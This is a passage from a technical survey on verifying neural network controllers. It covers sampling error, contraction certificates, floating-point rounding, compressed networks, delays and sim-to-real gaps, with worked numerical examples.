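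Cordeiro and colleagues mention a similar compromise for classifiers, called confidence-based robustness, which allows unstable answers only near a decision boundary. VNN-LIB, the standard query language for network verifiers, can't express this property without special tooling.

### A switching network in a pursuit game

*From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (Braun, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) measures how sampling affects a neural controller with jumps. In the game, a fast evader tries to leave a slower pursuer's surveillance range of 1 as soon as possible. The evader moves at speed 1.5 but has a limited turning rate, while the pursuer moves at speed 1 and can change direction instantly.

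The network was trained on optimal solutions, computed backwards in time, to give both players' commands for any relative position. The evader's best command jumps whenever the pursuer crosses the evader's line of travel, either in front of the evader or behind it, while the pursuer's command jumps only when it crosses in front.

Starting with the pursuer directly ahead at the edge of the range, they simulated the game with each player sampling at its own period:

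| Evader's sampling period | Pursuer's sampling period | Time until escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.4435 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.4410 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.2275 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.3090 |

When both players sampled quickly, the state slid along the line of the jump and the game matched the continuous optimum. Slowing only the pursuer's sampling let the evader escape about 6% sooner. When the pursuer is directly ahead, the evader can pass equally well on the left or the right. If the pursuer commits to one side for 0.2 time units, the evader has a chance to pass on the other.

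Once the pursuer is behind a slow evader, the evader's path departs far from the continuous one, but the game lasts nearly as long as before because the optimal paths merge there instead of separating. A tolerance on positions would have to be large in this case, even though the outcome hardly changes.

Braun and colleagues also estimated the effect of holding one command for 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 time units from many other positions. Sampling mattered in a cone around the line ahead of the evader and had almost no effect near the line behind it. These simulations cover only one game and do not give a bound, but they suggest that an engineer should examine what happens on either side of a jump before choosing the controller's sampling rate.

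### Contraction of a trained loop

A tolerance that holds for all time requires incremental stability, and training rarely provides evidence of it. A network that performs well in a thousand simulations may still make some neighbouring trajectories diverge. A contraction certificate rules this out throughout a region and gives the rate λ at which trajectories converge.

The certificate consists of a matrix M(x) for every state x, which defines how to measure small distances there. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop's right-hand side, and Ṁ the rate at which M changes as the state moves. The condition is

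MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ ⪯ −2λM,

where A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue. If it holds throughout a region, the distance between two trajectories, measured with M, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), as long as they and the shortest path between them stay inside. In the running example M can be 1 and J is −1, so the condition becomes −2 ≤ −2λ and λ = 1.

The condition has to hold at infinitely many states, so checking samples does not establish it. In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) bounds every entry of the matrices over a box of states and builds a single matrix from these bounds. If the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is not positive, the whole box satisfies the condition. Splitting the region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds. Davydov used the check during training to obtain a controller and a certificate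 for an inverted pendulum.

Davydov sets the rate to zero for simplicity, although his method also works with a positive rate. The choice matters for sampling because, at a rate of zero, nothing cancels the errors from held commands. Trajectories do not separate by themselves, but the tolerance still grows in proportion to time.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) scaled the idea up to a quadrotor with ten state variables. They trained two small networks together, one for the controller and one for M, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and ended with a proof that the loop contracts at a rate of 0.1. The proof holds for positions within 10 of the origin and speeds of up to 5, both along each axis, and for roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5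 degrees.

Two improvements made this possible. Their check needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corner matrices for ten variables, while the obvious method would need 2¹⁰⁰. They also rearranged the condition to suit interval arithmetic, which treats each appearance of a variable as if it could vary independently. In a one-variable example, the usual form of the condition gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction because part of it is positive. An equivalent form with fewer appearances of the variables gave a range from −5 to 0, which does.

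The certified rate gives only a loose bound on sampling error. M may vary between 1 and 50 times the identity matrix, so converting distances measured with M to ordinary distances can loosen the bound by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. It therefore takes about 20 seconds before the certificate guarantees that two trajectories are closer, in ordinary distance, than when they started. If held commands are wrong by at most w, the resulting tolerance is √50 w/0.1, or about 71w, so a command error of 0.01 could use up a margin of 0.7.

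Harapanahalli and colleagues do not guarantee that the quadrotor stays inside the certified region either, and in their simulations some trajectories left it before returning. They list this guarantee, along with limits on the commands, as future work. Anyone who wants a tolerance from the certificate must also prove that both the continuous and the sampled loop stay in the region.

Kinks are a problem here too, because J does not exist where a ReLU switches on or off. Davydov's main bound on the network's derivatives assumes a smooth, convex activation such as softplus. If M is constant and the region is convex, it is enough to check the condition on each smooth piece of a ReLU network, because the straight line between any two states consists of segments that each lie within one piece. This argument no longer works when M varies with the state.

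Some researchers instead build networks that contract by design. Davydov points out that this line of work solves a different problem, namely learning a dynamical system from data in such a way that it contracts everywhere. In a control loop the plant is given, and a contracting controller does not necessarily make the loop contract. For example, x′ = −x and y′ = −y both contract. Connect them as

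x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y + 2x,

and each equation still contracts if we treat the other variable as an outside input, but x + y now grows like e^t. A certificate has to cover the whole loop.

### A neural controller in Hybrid CSP

There appears to be no published use of the HCSP method on a neural controller. The water tank and the cruise control both have hand-written control laws.

A network with a continuous output would in some ways be an easier case than the water tank. One process would model the plant, and another would read the state once per period, compute the network's output in an assignment and send it to the plant. If the model has no conditionals that depend on the state and no boundary on the plant's motion, it meets both conditions of robust safety for any ε₀.

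The difficulty would be error growth over many periods. In the running example with τ = 0.1, suppose that the model and the program differ by e at a reading. The network doubles the difference in the command. A proof that handles the plant and the network separately has to assume that the two errors add up, so after one period the bound is

e^0.1 e + 2(e^0.1 − 1)e ≈ 1.32e.

After ten seconds the bound has grown by a factor of about 8 × 10^11. The actual difference e shrinks to 0.895e each period, because the network's error opposes the plant's. A contraction certificate for the whole loop accounts for this cancellation, but neither the 2016 theorem nor the 2024 one can use such a certificate.

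## What do rounding, quantised weights and late outputs add to the error?

The bounds on sampling error assume that the deployed controller computes exactly the function in the proof and that each command takes effect as soon as the controller reads the state. In a real program, however, rounding and quantised weights cause an output error η, and computing time means that each command is based on an older reading of the state. Both effects enter the tolerance through the same formula, so we can add them.

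### The same network in different arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and activations as real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In double precision with rounding down, adding from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Computing 2^53 − 2^53 first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

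Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the real-valued network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not prevent this. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and happens to subtract first. Its interval contains only 1, which is correct for the real-valued sum, but a program that adds from left to right outputs 0.

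Verifiers rarely have information about the order of the arithmetic operations. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers use to read a network, does not record it. Parallel hardware can change the order from run to run, and the software that runs the network may change it by fusing layers or switching algorithms to save time. An attacker can exploit this, as Szász and colleagues showed by building classifiers that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their answers in one particular environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

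Without an attacker, rounding usually has a tiny effect. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied three image classifiers and a formally verified program that certifies, assuming exact arithmetic, that no change smaller than a given size alters an image's class. Some of these certificates are false when the classifiers run in 32-bit arithmetic, but the false ones Murray found were for changes of 4 × 10^(−8) to 2 × 10^(−6). In 16-bit arithmetic the range was 0.0004 to 0.009. At the sizes people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

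However, this depends on the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the certificates stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates became false. A similar change to a classifier of colour photographs, with a constant of four million, made at least 370 (7.9%) of its certificates false.

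In the running example, the network's command is −2x, which normally has no rounding error because doubling a number is exact in binary. Suppose the program instead computes −((2x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000), which is mathematically equal to −2x. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the command can be wrong by 0.031. Sampling at τ = 0.1 left only 0.011 of the 0.05 safety margin.

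The rounded command also jumps between multiples of 0.0625, even when two states are arbitrarily close, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the region of interest. Analysing a control loop requires the same two numbers, L and η. Murray's method covers ReLU networks but not smooth activations such as tanh, because computing tanh itself involves rounding.

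Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as scaled integers, so sums come out the same in any order unless they overflow. But it is coarser, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that 8 bits are usual. If 8 bits have to cover commands from −2 to 2, the steps are about 0.016 wide, and rounding the output alone causes an error of up to 0.008.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Engineers may also replace the verified network with a smaller one that runs faster. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, apply approximate bisimulation to the two networks themselves. They call networks κ and κ̂ approximately bisimilar with precision ε on a set of inputs X if, for every input in X, the two outputs are at most ε apart. Their definition also includes matching conditions, which add nothing for feedforward networks. The smallest valid ε is the output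 error,

η = sup over x in X of ‖κ(x) − κ̂(x)‖.

(As printed, their definition takes the largest valid ε, which cannot be what they mean, because every number above a valid ε is also valid.)

To compute η, they merge the two networks into one:

1. Place the networks side by side and give them the same input, with zero weights between them.
2. If one has fewer layers, pad it with layers that pass their values on unchanged.
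3. Add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other.
4. Compute the set of outputs that the merged network can produce from X, and take the largest norm in it.

If the software overestimates the set in the last step, the result is an upper bound on η, which is still safe to use. Merging the networks also turns the question of whether they agree into a question about one network. This is useful because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, the standard query language for verifiers can refer to only one network at a time, so it cannot directly express that two networks agree.

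Xiang and Shao compressed a random network with five hidden layers of 50 units into one with two hidden layers of 10, and found an error of 26.1. They then compressed 27 of the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 units, to the same small size. They verified that each small network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For this check they widened the unsafe region by ε, so that a proof would also hold for the original network.

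| Original network | Result on the small network | Number | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Proved safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 |
| Safe | Uncertain | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 |
| Unsafe | Uncertain | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 |

Among the safe networks, every success had a smaller ε than every failure, so compression worked as long as the small network was close enough to the original.

Verifying the small networks first saves only about 19% of the time. Verifying all the originals took 2,238 seconds. Verifying the small networks took 13, but the nine uncertain cases still have to be checked on the originals, which takes 1,792 seconds. The saving may be smaller, because the 13 seconds may not include computing ε, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the whole original.

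An engineer who verifies the large network and deploys the small one can use the same ε, because the relation holds in both directions. If the controller picks the action with the best score, however, a small η does not guarantee a small difference in behaviour. The two networks are certain to choose the same action only where the best score exceeds the second best by more than 2η.

### Choosing the error first

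More recent tools fix η in advance and generate a network that stays within it, instead of measuring η after compression.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) combines two existing tools into one called Nexus. POLAR-Express computes the states that the loop can reach within a time limit, allowing for errors in the network's output up to a chosen bound. If none of these states is unsafe, Aster produces a fixed-point version of the network whose error provably stays within that bound. Aster uses mixed precision, giving different operations different numbers of bits. With uniform precision, every operation would need more bits as soon as one did.

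Harikishan tried Nexus on 12 control problems, including pendulums, a cruise control and an aircraft. It produced safe implementations for seven with a permitted error of 0.001 and for eight with 0.00001. Reducing the permitted error a hundredfold added only one safe implementation, which suggests that rounding was not the main obstacle in the other four. Nexus also writes the code as loops that a compiler can parallelise for programmable chips, which reduced the computing time on all the benchmarks. Faster code also helps the safety argument, because it shortens the delay before each command.

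Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid the output error by training controllers directly as Boolean circuits, made mostly of small lookup tables. Each circuit divides the state space into cells and outputs one integer for each cell. They verify the same circuit that runs on the chip, so η is zero.

However, the command jumps at every border between cells, so the Lipschitz bounds on sampling error do not apply. Kresse and colleagues instead follow boxes of states through the plant's equations while the controller holds its command, including the states between readings. When a box reaches an unsafe state, their program changes the output in a few cells and checks again. In a cruise-control problem, it repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average and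 added about 211 lookup tables to each circuit. They assume that each command takes effect at the moment of the reading, so a computing delay would need separate treatment.

### From output error to state error

For a continuous loop that contracts at a rate λ, holding the command gives a tolerance of Lᵤ L m/λ, where m is the largest distance between the sampled state and the reading in use. The deployed network makes the command wrong by up to η more, so the tolerance becomes

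Lᵤ(L m + η)/λ.

In the running example, Lᵤ and λ are both 1, L is 2, and m is 0.105 for τ = 0.1. An output error of 0.01 therefore raises the tolerance from about 0.21 to about 0.22. The error also makes the plant move further between readings, which increases m by 1% but adds only another 0.002 to the tolerance.

The quadrotor certificate of Harapanahalli and colleagues multiplies command errors by about 71, so even the 0.001 error that Nexus allows would add 0.07 to the error bound. Without a proof of contraction, only the Grönwall bound is left. In the running example, an output error of 0.01 adds 0.06 to that bound after one second and 1.3 after two.

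Errors with the same η can behave differently over time. Suppose that compression changes the weight 2 in the running example to 1.99. The output error is then at most 0.01 for states between −1 and 1. If the controller acts continuously, the state still goes to zero and stays within 0.004 of the original loop. Now suppose instead that the program rounds each command to the nearest multiple of 0.02. The output error is again at most 0.01, but for states below 0.005 the command rounds to zero and the unstable plant pushes the state away again. Starting from 1, the state ends up hovering at 0.005 while the command switches between 0 and −0.02. The tolerance covers both cases, but the state converges to zero only with the compressed network.

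### Delay and irregular sampling

Hybrid CSP has an extension for delays. Yan and colleagues introduced it in 2017 by allowing equations of the form

x′(t) = f(x(t), x(t − r)),

where the rate of change also depends on the state r seconds ago. Their code generator works much as it does without delays. It starts with a step h equal to r, runs Euler's method and keeps a bound on the accumulated error. Whenever two consecutive states, together with their error bounds, span more than the required precision, it halves h and starts again. Halving ensures that r stays a whole number of steps, so the program can always look up the old state.

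The theorem assumes a constant delay, a time limit T, a continuously differentiable f and a process that is robustly safe with a margin ε₀. A ReLU network inside the equation violates the condition on f. For a tolerance ε below ε₀, the original and discretised processes are approximately bisimilar up to time T if a suitable step size h exists. If only communications interrupt the equations, a small enough h always works. If an equation can also end at a boundary, h has to lie between δ/2 and δ, and no step size in that range may be accurate enough.

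Yan and colleagues tested the method on the water tank with r = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and a time limit of 10. The program reached h = 0.025 after two halvings. However, the delay appears only in the outflow equation, which uses the average of the present level and the level 0.1 seconds earlier. The controller receives the present level, and its commands arrive immediately. The generated code contains the same delay as the model, so ε does not measure the delay's effect on the loop. Ordinary Hybrid CSP is enough to model a fixed computing time. The controller process can read the state, wait 0.02 seconds and then send its command, while the plant continues under the old one.

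Some controllers read the state at irregular times to reduce communication. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, study two ways of choosing these times for a neural controller. In event-triggered control, a monitor checks the state regularly and sends it to the network only if it has moved too far since the last transmission. More movement is allowed when the state is farther from the target. In self-triggered control, a program predicts at each transmission when the next one will be necessary, so the state doesn't have to be monitored in between.

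For each scheme, Ma and colleagues give a set of matrix inequalities that a convex optimiser can solve. A solution proves that the loop converges to its target from every starting state in a certain ellipsoid. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that must decrease from one check to the next in the event-triggered scheme, and from one transmission to the next in the self-triggered one, but may rise in between. Ma and colleagues note a trade-off between saving computation by checking the state less often and the size of the ellipsoid they can certify.

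These conditions do not give a tolerance between two loops. The plant model also advances in discrete steps, so the proof does not cover what happens within a step, and the paper leaves transmission delays to future work. The conditions do not cover accidental gaps either, because the trigger permits a long interval only while the state stays close to the last reading or the prediction allows it, whereas an overloaded processor can miss a deadline at any time.

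### An error budget for the running example

A bound on the age of the readings covers both delays and missed deadlines. In this version of the running example, τ = 0.1, the output error is 0.01, and each command takes effect 0.02 seconds after its reading. Both loops start from the same state between −1 and 1, and a command computed from that state is already in force at time zero.

1. **Age.** Each command stays in force until the next one arrives, so the reading behind it is between 0.02 and 0.12 seconds old. Without the delay, the age was between 0 and 0.1.
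2. **Movement.** Solving the plant's equation over 0.12 seconds shows that the state moves by at most (e^0.12 − 1)(1 + 0.01) = 0.129 from that reading. This uses the fact that all readings lie between −1 and 1. They do, because each new reading is at most 0.984 in size if the previous two were in that range.
3. **Command.** The network doubles this distance to 0.258, and the output error raises it to 0.268.
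4. **State.** Since Lᵤ and λ are both 1, the tolerance is also 0.268.

The example is simple enough to compare these tolerances with the true distances, assuming the worst output error at every reading:

| What the deployed loop includes | Proved tolerance | True largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling every 0.1 seconds | 0.210 | 0.039 |
| The above and an output error of 0.01 | 0.222 | 0.045 |
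| The above and a delay of 0.02 seconds | 0.268 | 0.064 |
| The above and every second command lost | 0.507 | 0.11 |

The last row treats a missed deadline as a longer delay. If a command is not ready in time and the program discards it, the previous command stays active for another 0.1 seconds, and the reading it was computed from can be 0.22 seconds old. The tolerance of 0.507 holds as long as the controller never loses two commands in a row.

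With a safety margin of 0.05, the true distance is small enough in the first two rows but not in the third. A delay of a fifth of a sampling period therefore increases the distance more than the output error does here, and by enough that the proof no longer transfers. Sampling twice as fast would bring the true distance back within the margin, to 0.042, even with the delay and the output error.

The proved tolerance would still exceed the margin of 0.05 at any sampling rate. As τ goes to zero, the age of the readings falls to 0.02 seconds and the tolerance falls to 2(e^0.02 − 1)(1.01) + 0.01, which is 0.051. To prove this loop safe with that margin, an engineer would have to shorten the delay, reduce the output error or find a tighter bound.

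## Can the relation be learned, and does it cover errors in the plant model?

Every tolerance so far compares two loops that contain the same plant model, so a proof that relates a model to its code gives no information about the distance between the model and the physical plant. That distance needs its own tolerance, which an engineer has to derive from measurements because it can't be calculated from the model alone.

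A small error in the plant model can push the sampled loop past its safety margin. Suppose the physical plant in the running example follows x′ = 0.95x + u instead of x′ = x + u. With τ = 0.1, the largest distance between the sampled loop and the continuous specification rises from 0.039 to 0.057, above the safety margin of 0.05. If the coefficient is 1.05 instead, the distance falls to 0.020, because the modelling error and the sampling error partly cancel.

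If the model's rate of change is wrong by at most w, the contraction bound grows by w/λ. Here w is 0.05 for states between −1 and 1, so the modelling error alone uses up the whole margin. This is true whichever sign the error has, because a proof must cover the worse case.

### Learning the relation from samples

The bisimulation functions in earlier sections came from equations, but a detailed simulator or a real machine may not have usable ones. Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, train neural networks to represent the relation instead. They want to take a controller that works on a source system, such as a simple car model, and use it on a target system, such as a more detailed one. Both systems advance in discrete time, and both can be black boxes that can be run but not inspected, as long as their Lipschitz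 constants are known.

One network, V, takes a source state z and a target state x and returns a score between 0 and 1. A pair is related if its score is at least 0.5 and the two states' outputs are at most ε apart. A high score means a good match, the reverse of a classical bisimulation function. Nadali and colleagues switched to scores because training with classical bisimulation functions was numerically unstable. A second network, the interface, takes both states and the source's command and returns a command for the target. When the system runs, the original controller steers a simulated copy of the source, and the interface translates each of the controller's commands for the target.

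The relation only requires the target, which is the deployed system, to match every step of the source, which is the verified one. Safety usually needs the verified system to match the deployed one instead. Here the first direction is enough, because the interface chooses the target's commands so that every deployed run follows some run of the source. The starting states need more care, because the method pairs every source starting state with a target state, but a real car may start in a state that has no counterpart in the source.

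Training uses a grid with spacing Δ for the states and μ for the source's commands. It also uses two margins, α for the scores and σ for the outputs. Write z⁺ and x⁺ for the states one step later. The networks must meet three conditions on the grid:

1. **Start.** Every source starting state has a target starting state with V(z, x) ≥ 0.5 + α.
2. **Closeness.** If the outputs at z⁺ and x⁺ are less than ε − σ apart, V(z, x) is at least 0.5 + α. Otherwise it is below 0.5 − α.
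3. **Persistence.** If V(z, x) ≥ 0.5 + α, then V(z⁺, x⁺) ≥ V(z, x) + α.

The program trains one network for 500 iterations, then the other, and continues until all the conditions hold. Lipschitz constants then extend the result from the grid to the whole domain:

1. Every pair of states with outputs at most ε apart differs from some grid pair by at most Δ/2 in each variable.
2. Over that distance, V changes by at most L_V Δ/2, where L_V is its Lipschitz constant. If this is no more than α, a pair next to a grid pair with a score of 0.5 + α still has a score of at least 0.5.
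3. One step of the two systems can stretch the small difference only by a known factor. If this changes the distance between the next outputs by at most σ, that distance stays within ε.
4. A similar inequality keeps the next pair's score at 0.5 or above, so the next pair is related too.

No separate verification of the trained networks is then necessary. Nadali and colleagues tested the method on two problems:

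| | Vehicle | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Car with 3 state variables and constant speed | Single pendulum, 2 state variables |
| Target | Car with 5 state variables | Double pendulum, 4 state variables |
| Output | Position | Angle and angular velocity of the first joint |
| Tolerance ε | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Grid spacing Δ | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Training time | 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| Grid pairs reported | 5 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁶ |
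| Grid pairs needed for full coverage | about 4 × 10²¹ | about 9 × 10⁸ |

The last two rows, which compare the reported data with the size of the domain, are inconsistent. Fifty million pairs could cover the vehicle's domain with a spacing no finer than about 0.15. At that spacing, the score could change by 1.7 between a grid pair and its neighbours, which is more than the margin α of 0.3.

The persistence condition also can't hold as printed. With α = 0.3, it requires a pair with a score of 0.8 to lead to one with a score of at least 1.1, but the maximum score is 1. This looks like a fixable error, since the extension argument for the vehicle needs the next score to exceed 0.5 by only about 0.026.

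A more serious problem is that the pendulum's interface reacts too weakly to the source's command. Source commands of +1 and −1 lead to source angular velocities 0.182 apart after one step. The interface has a reported Lipschitz constant of 0.0517, so its command differs by at most 0.103 between these two cases, and the target's angular velocity by at most 0.031. In at least one case, the target therefore ends up more than 0.07 from the source, exceeding the ε of 0.05. The vehicle's interface has an even smaller constant, 0.0000832, so it gives almost the same command everywhere.

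Nadali and colleagues show simulated runs of both problems, but with these numbers neither case study proves its tolerance.

### The cost of covering a state space

With 100 points per axis, a grid has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. A simulator that computes a million steps per second would need more than 11 days to try one command at each of the 10¹² points. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the work by 64.

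The grid for a relation covers pairs of states, so two systems with only three state variables each need a six-dimensional grid. Comparing two models of the ten-variable quadrotor from an earlier section would take 20 dimensions and 10⁴⁰ points. The grid can be made smaller by leaving out pairs whose outputs are more than ε apart, but the count for the vehicle above already excludes them.

Nadali and colleagues say this exponential growth limits their method. They suggest using monotonicity, the property that a larger state or command always leads to a larger next state. The corners of a box then bound what happens inside it, so a program needs to check far fewer points.

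### A learner and a solver

If the equations are available, a solver can replace the grid. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a loop in which a learner trains a network on sampled behaviour and an SMT solver checks the result against the full model. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The network certifies the property, as a Lyapunov function certifies stability.

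This loop can also find the bisimulation function that we checked by hand for the running example. With τ = 0.1, the learner looks for a function of the form V = |x − y| + c|x|, where x is the continuous state and y is the sampled one.

1. The learner proposes c = 0.
2. The solver looks for a pair of states from which V increases. It finds x = y = 1, where V is 0 now and 0.010 one period later.
3. The learner adds this pair to its data. V does not increase there if c is at least e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.1052, so it proposes 0.106.
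4. The solver looks again and finds that no such pair exists, which proves that the function is valid for every x and y.

The learner can use any method, even one whose guesses are often bad, because the proof relies only on the solver. In the last step, the solver rules out infinitely many pairs at once, without a grid. But the search can take a very long time when there are many variables, as with the multi-resolution method of Coppola and colleagues.

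Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe used a similar idea for neural abstractions in 2022. A neural abstraction replaces the plant's equation x′ = f(x) with

x′ = N(x) + d,

where N is a network and d is a bounded disturbance. The learner fits N to samples of f, and the solver looks for a state at which f and N differ by more than d allows. If there is none, every trajectory of the plant is also a trajectory of the abstraction. As Coppola and colleagues explain, the result is a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between linear equations with disturbances.

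The approximation error therefore becomes part of the model. Abate notes that one can instead add the error to the requirement, which for safety means widening the unsafe set by ε. Putting it in the model can be less conservative, because d can vary from place to place.

Bisimulation learning, which Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer introduced in 2024, searches for a smaller model and the relation connecting it to the original. According to Coppola and colleagues, it applies to systems with discrete states and produces a stutter bisimulation. This relation ignores steps that leave the observation unchanged, so a program that waits three steps before opening a valve can match one that waits five. It preserves the order of events but not their timing, and it has no tolerance ε.

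All these proofs cover the equations that the solver received. If those equations describe the plant wrongly, the solver cannot detect it.

### Measuring the gap to a simulator

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, measure how far a simple model is from a detailed simulator. For each state variable they look for a function g with

|simulator's next value − model's next value| ≤ g(x, u)

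for every state x and command u in a chosen region. They run both systems for one period from a grid of states and commands, then train a network that lies above every observed gap and stays as low as possible. The gap includes the numerical error of the model, which in their pendulum example advances by Euler steps.

Between grid points the true gap may be larger, so the method adds an allowance that depends on the grid spacing and on the Lipschitz constants of the network and the gap. One test uses a Mecanum robot, whose wheels let it move in any direction. The network's largest value for the first coordinate is 0.11 and the allowance is about 0.20, so the proved gap can reach 0.31, compared with the robot's maximum movement of 0.3 along each axis in one period.

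Most of the allowance, 0.17, comes from the steepness of the network, whose Lipschitz constant is set to 10. Replacing the network with a constant value of 0.11 removes that part, leaving an allowance of 0.025 and a bound of about 0.135. The neural bound is never below 0.20, so the constant value gives a tighter bound at every point in this test. A network would do better only if it were much flatter or the grid were much finer.

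The measured gap was nevertheless useful. Sangeerth and Jagtap first designed a controller for the simple model alone, and in the simulator the robot hit an obstacle. They then added a disturbance of size g to the model and designed a controller to handle it, and with that controller the robot reached its target. In a similar test with a pendulum, only the controller designed with the gap kept the angle within its limits. Both controllers came from a search over a finite model, but g covers all commands in the region, so someone verifying a neural controller could use it too.

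The tolerance needed for a whole run is larger than the gap over one period, because errors accumulate. In the running example, each period multiplies the existing error by 0.895 and adds a new gap of at most g, so the total can approach g/(1 − 0.895), or about 9.5g. Sampling leaves 0.011 of the safety margin, so g would have to be below about 0.0012.

These tests use only simulators, and Sangeerth and Jagtap leave experiments on real machines for future work. A follow-up, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026), extends the idea to simulators with random behaviour and tests it on a simulated TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) and a simulated pendulum. The difference between the simulator and the physical machine still needs its own tolerance.

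The measurement is hard to repeat on hardware because it needs so much data. A square grid as fine as the one for the Mecanum robot has about 460 million combinations of state and command. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half. At 0.3 seconds per sample, a real robot would take more than four years, not counting the time to return it to each starting state.

### Proofs and probabilities

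These methods give different kinds of guarantee:

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and solver | Equations of the systems | Proof about those equations |
| Neural simulation relation | Two simulators, a complete grid and valid Lipschitz constants | Proof if all the conditions hold |
| Neural gap function | A model, a simulator, a complete grid and valid Lipschitz constants | Proof for the measured region |
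| Stochastic simulation relation | Two systems with random behaviour | Probabilistic |
| Stochastic gap function | A model and a stochastic simulator | Holds with high confidence |

*Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) introduces the stochastic simulation relation and extends the 2024 method to systems with random disturbances.

In practice, the two grid methods may not give proofs either. Both papers allow estimating the systems' Lipschitz constants from samples, and Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the gap's constant this way too. If an estimate is too low, the true gap may exceed the proved bound somewhere between the grid points.

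A guarantee that holds with a given probability at each step is weaker than one that holds with that probability over a whole run. If each step independently stays within its bound with probability 0.999, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of exceeding the bound at least once. If any link in the chain from specification to machine is probabilistic, the guarantee for the whole chain is also probabilistic, however rigorous the other links are. The chance that at least one link fails is no more than the sum of the links' individual chances of failing.

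### Outside the measured region

A measured gap covers only the states where it was measured. Suppose the motor in the running example cannot produce a command larger than 2 in either direction. Between −1 and 1, the network's commands stay within this limit, so the plant and the model agree and the measured gap is zero. At x = 2.1, the network commands −4.2 but the motor produces only −2. The rate of change is then 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, so the state moves away from zero and never returns, while the model predicts a quick return.

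A safety proof must therefore also show that the system stays in the measured region, which can be done one period at a time. If the state is in the region now, the gap bound holds for the next step. If the model's next state, widened by the gap, also lies in the region, the argument applies again. Sangeerth and Jagtap's pendulum controller meets this requirement because the limits it enforces lie inside the region where they measured the gap.

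The vehicle example of Nadali and colleagues violates their method's assumption that the systems never leave their domains. The source car drives at constant speed, and its heading always stays within 1 radian of straight ahead, so it moves forward by at least 0.054 per step. The domain is 8 long, so the car must leave it within 149 steps. The simulated run has 1,000 steps, so the relation guarantees nothing for most of it.

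The gap can also change while the state stays in the region. A heavier load, a worn tyre or a wet road alters how the plant responds, but g depends only on the state and the command. To catch such changes, a program on the machine can compare each reading with the model's prediction and switch to a backup controller if the difference exceeds g. By then the machine has deviated from the model by more than the proof assumes, so the backup needs enough room to recover.

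## Can the neural loop be verified without comparing two systems?

A sampling tolerance extends a safety proof from the continuous specification to the sampled loop, so it is useful only if that proof exists. Such proofs are scarce for neural controllers. Several methods also prove the sampled loop safe directly, without using the continuous specification, so they need no tolerance.

### A network that acts at every instant

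The taxiing study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues aims at the kind of result a comparison starts from, because its network steers the aircraft continuously. (Part of the network generates the camera image for each position and heading.) Reachability tools, which compute every state a system can get into, handle differential equations well but not a large network inside them. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore approximated the network piece by piece:

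1. They divided the range of sideways positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. From each cell they simulated random trajectories for one time step, drew a region around them and enlarged it.
3. They fitted a linear control law to the network's outputs in that region and added an uncertainty interval to cover the differences.
4. A reachability tool called CORA computed which cells the aircraft could occupy at the end of the step. If the aircraft could leave the region during the step, they enlarged the region and repeated the calculation.
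5. They joined the cells into a graph and searched backwards from those where the aircraft is off the runway. If the search never reaches a cell, an aircraft that starts there stays on the runway for unlimited time.

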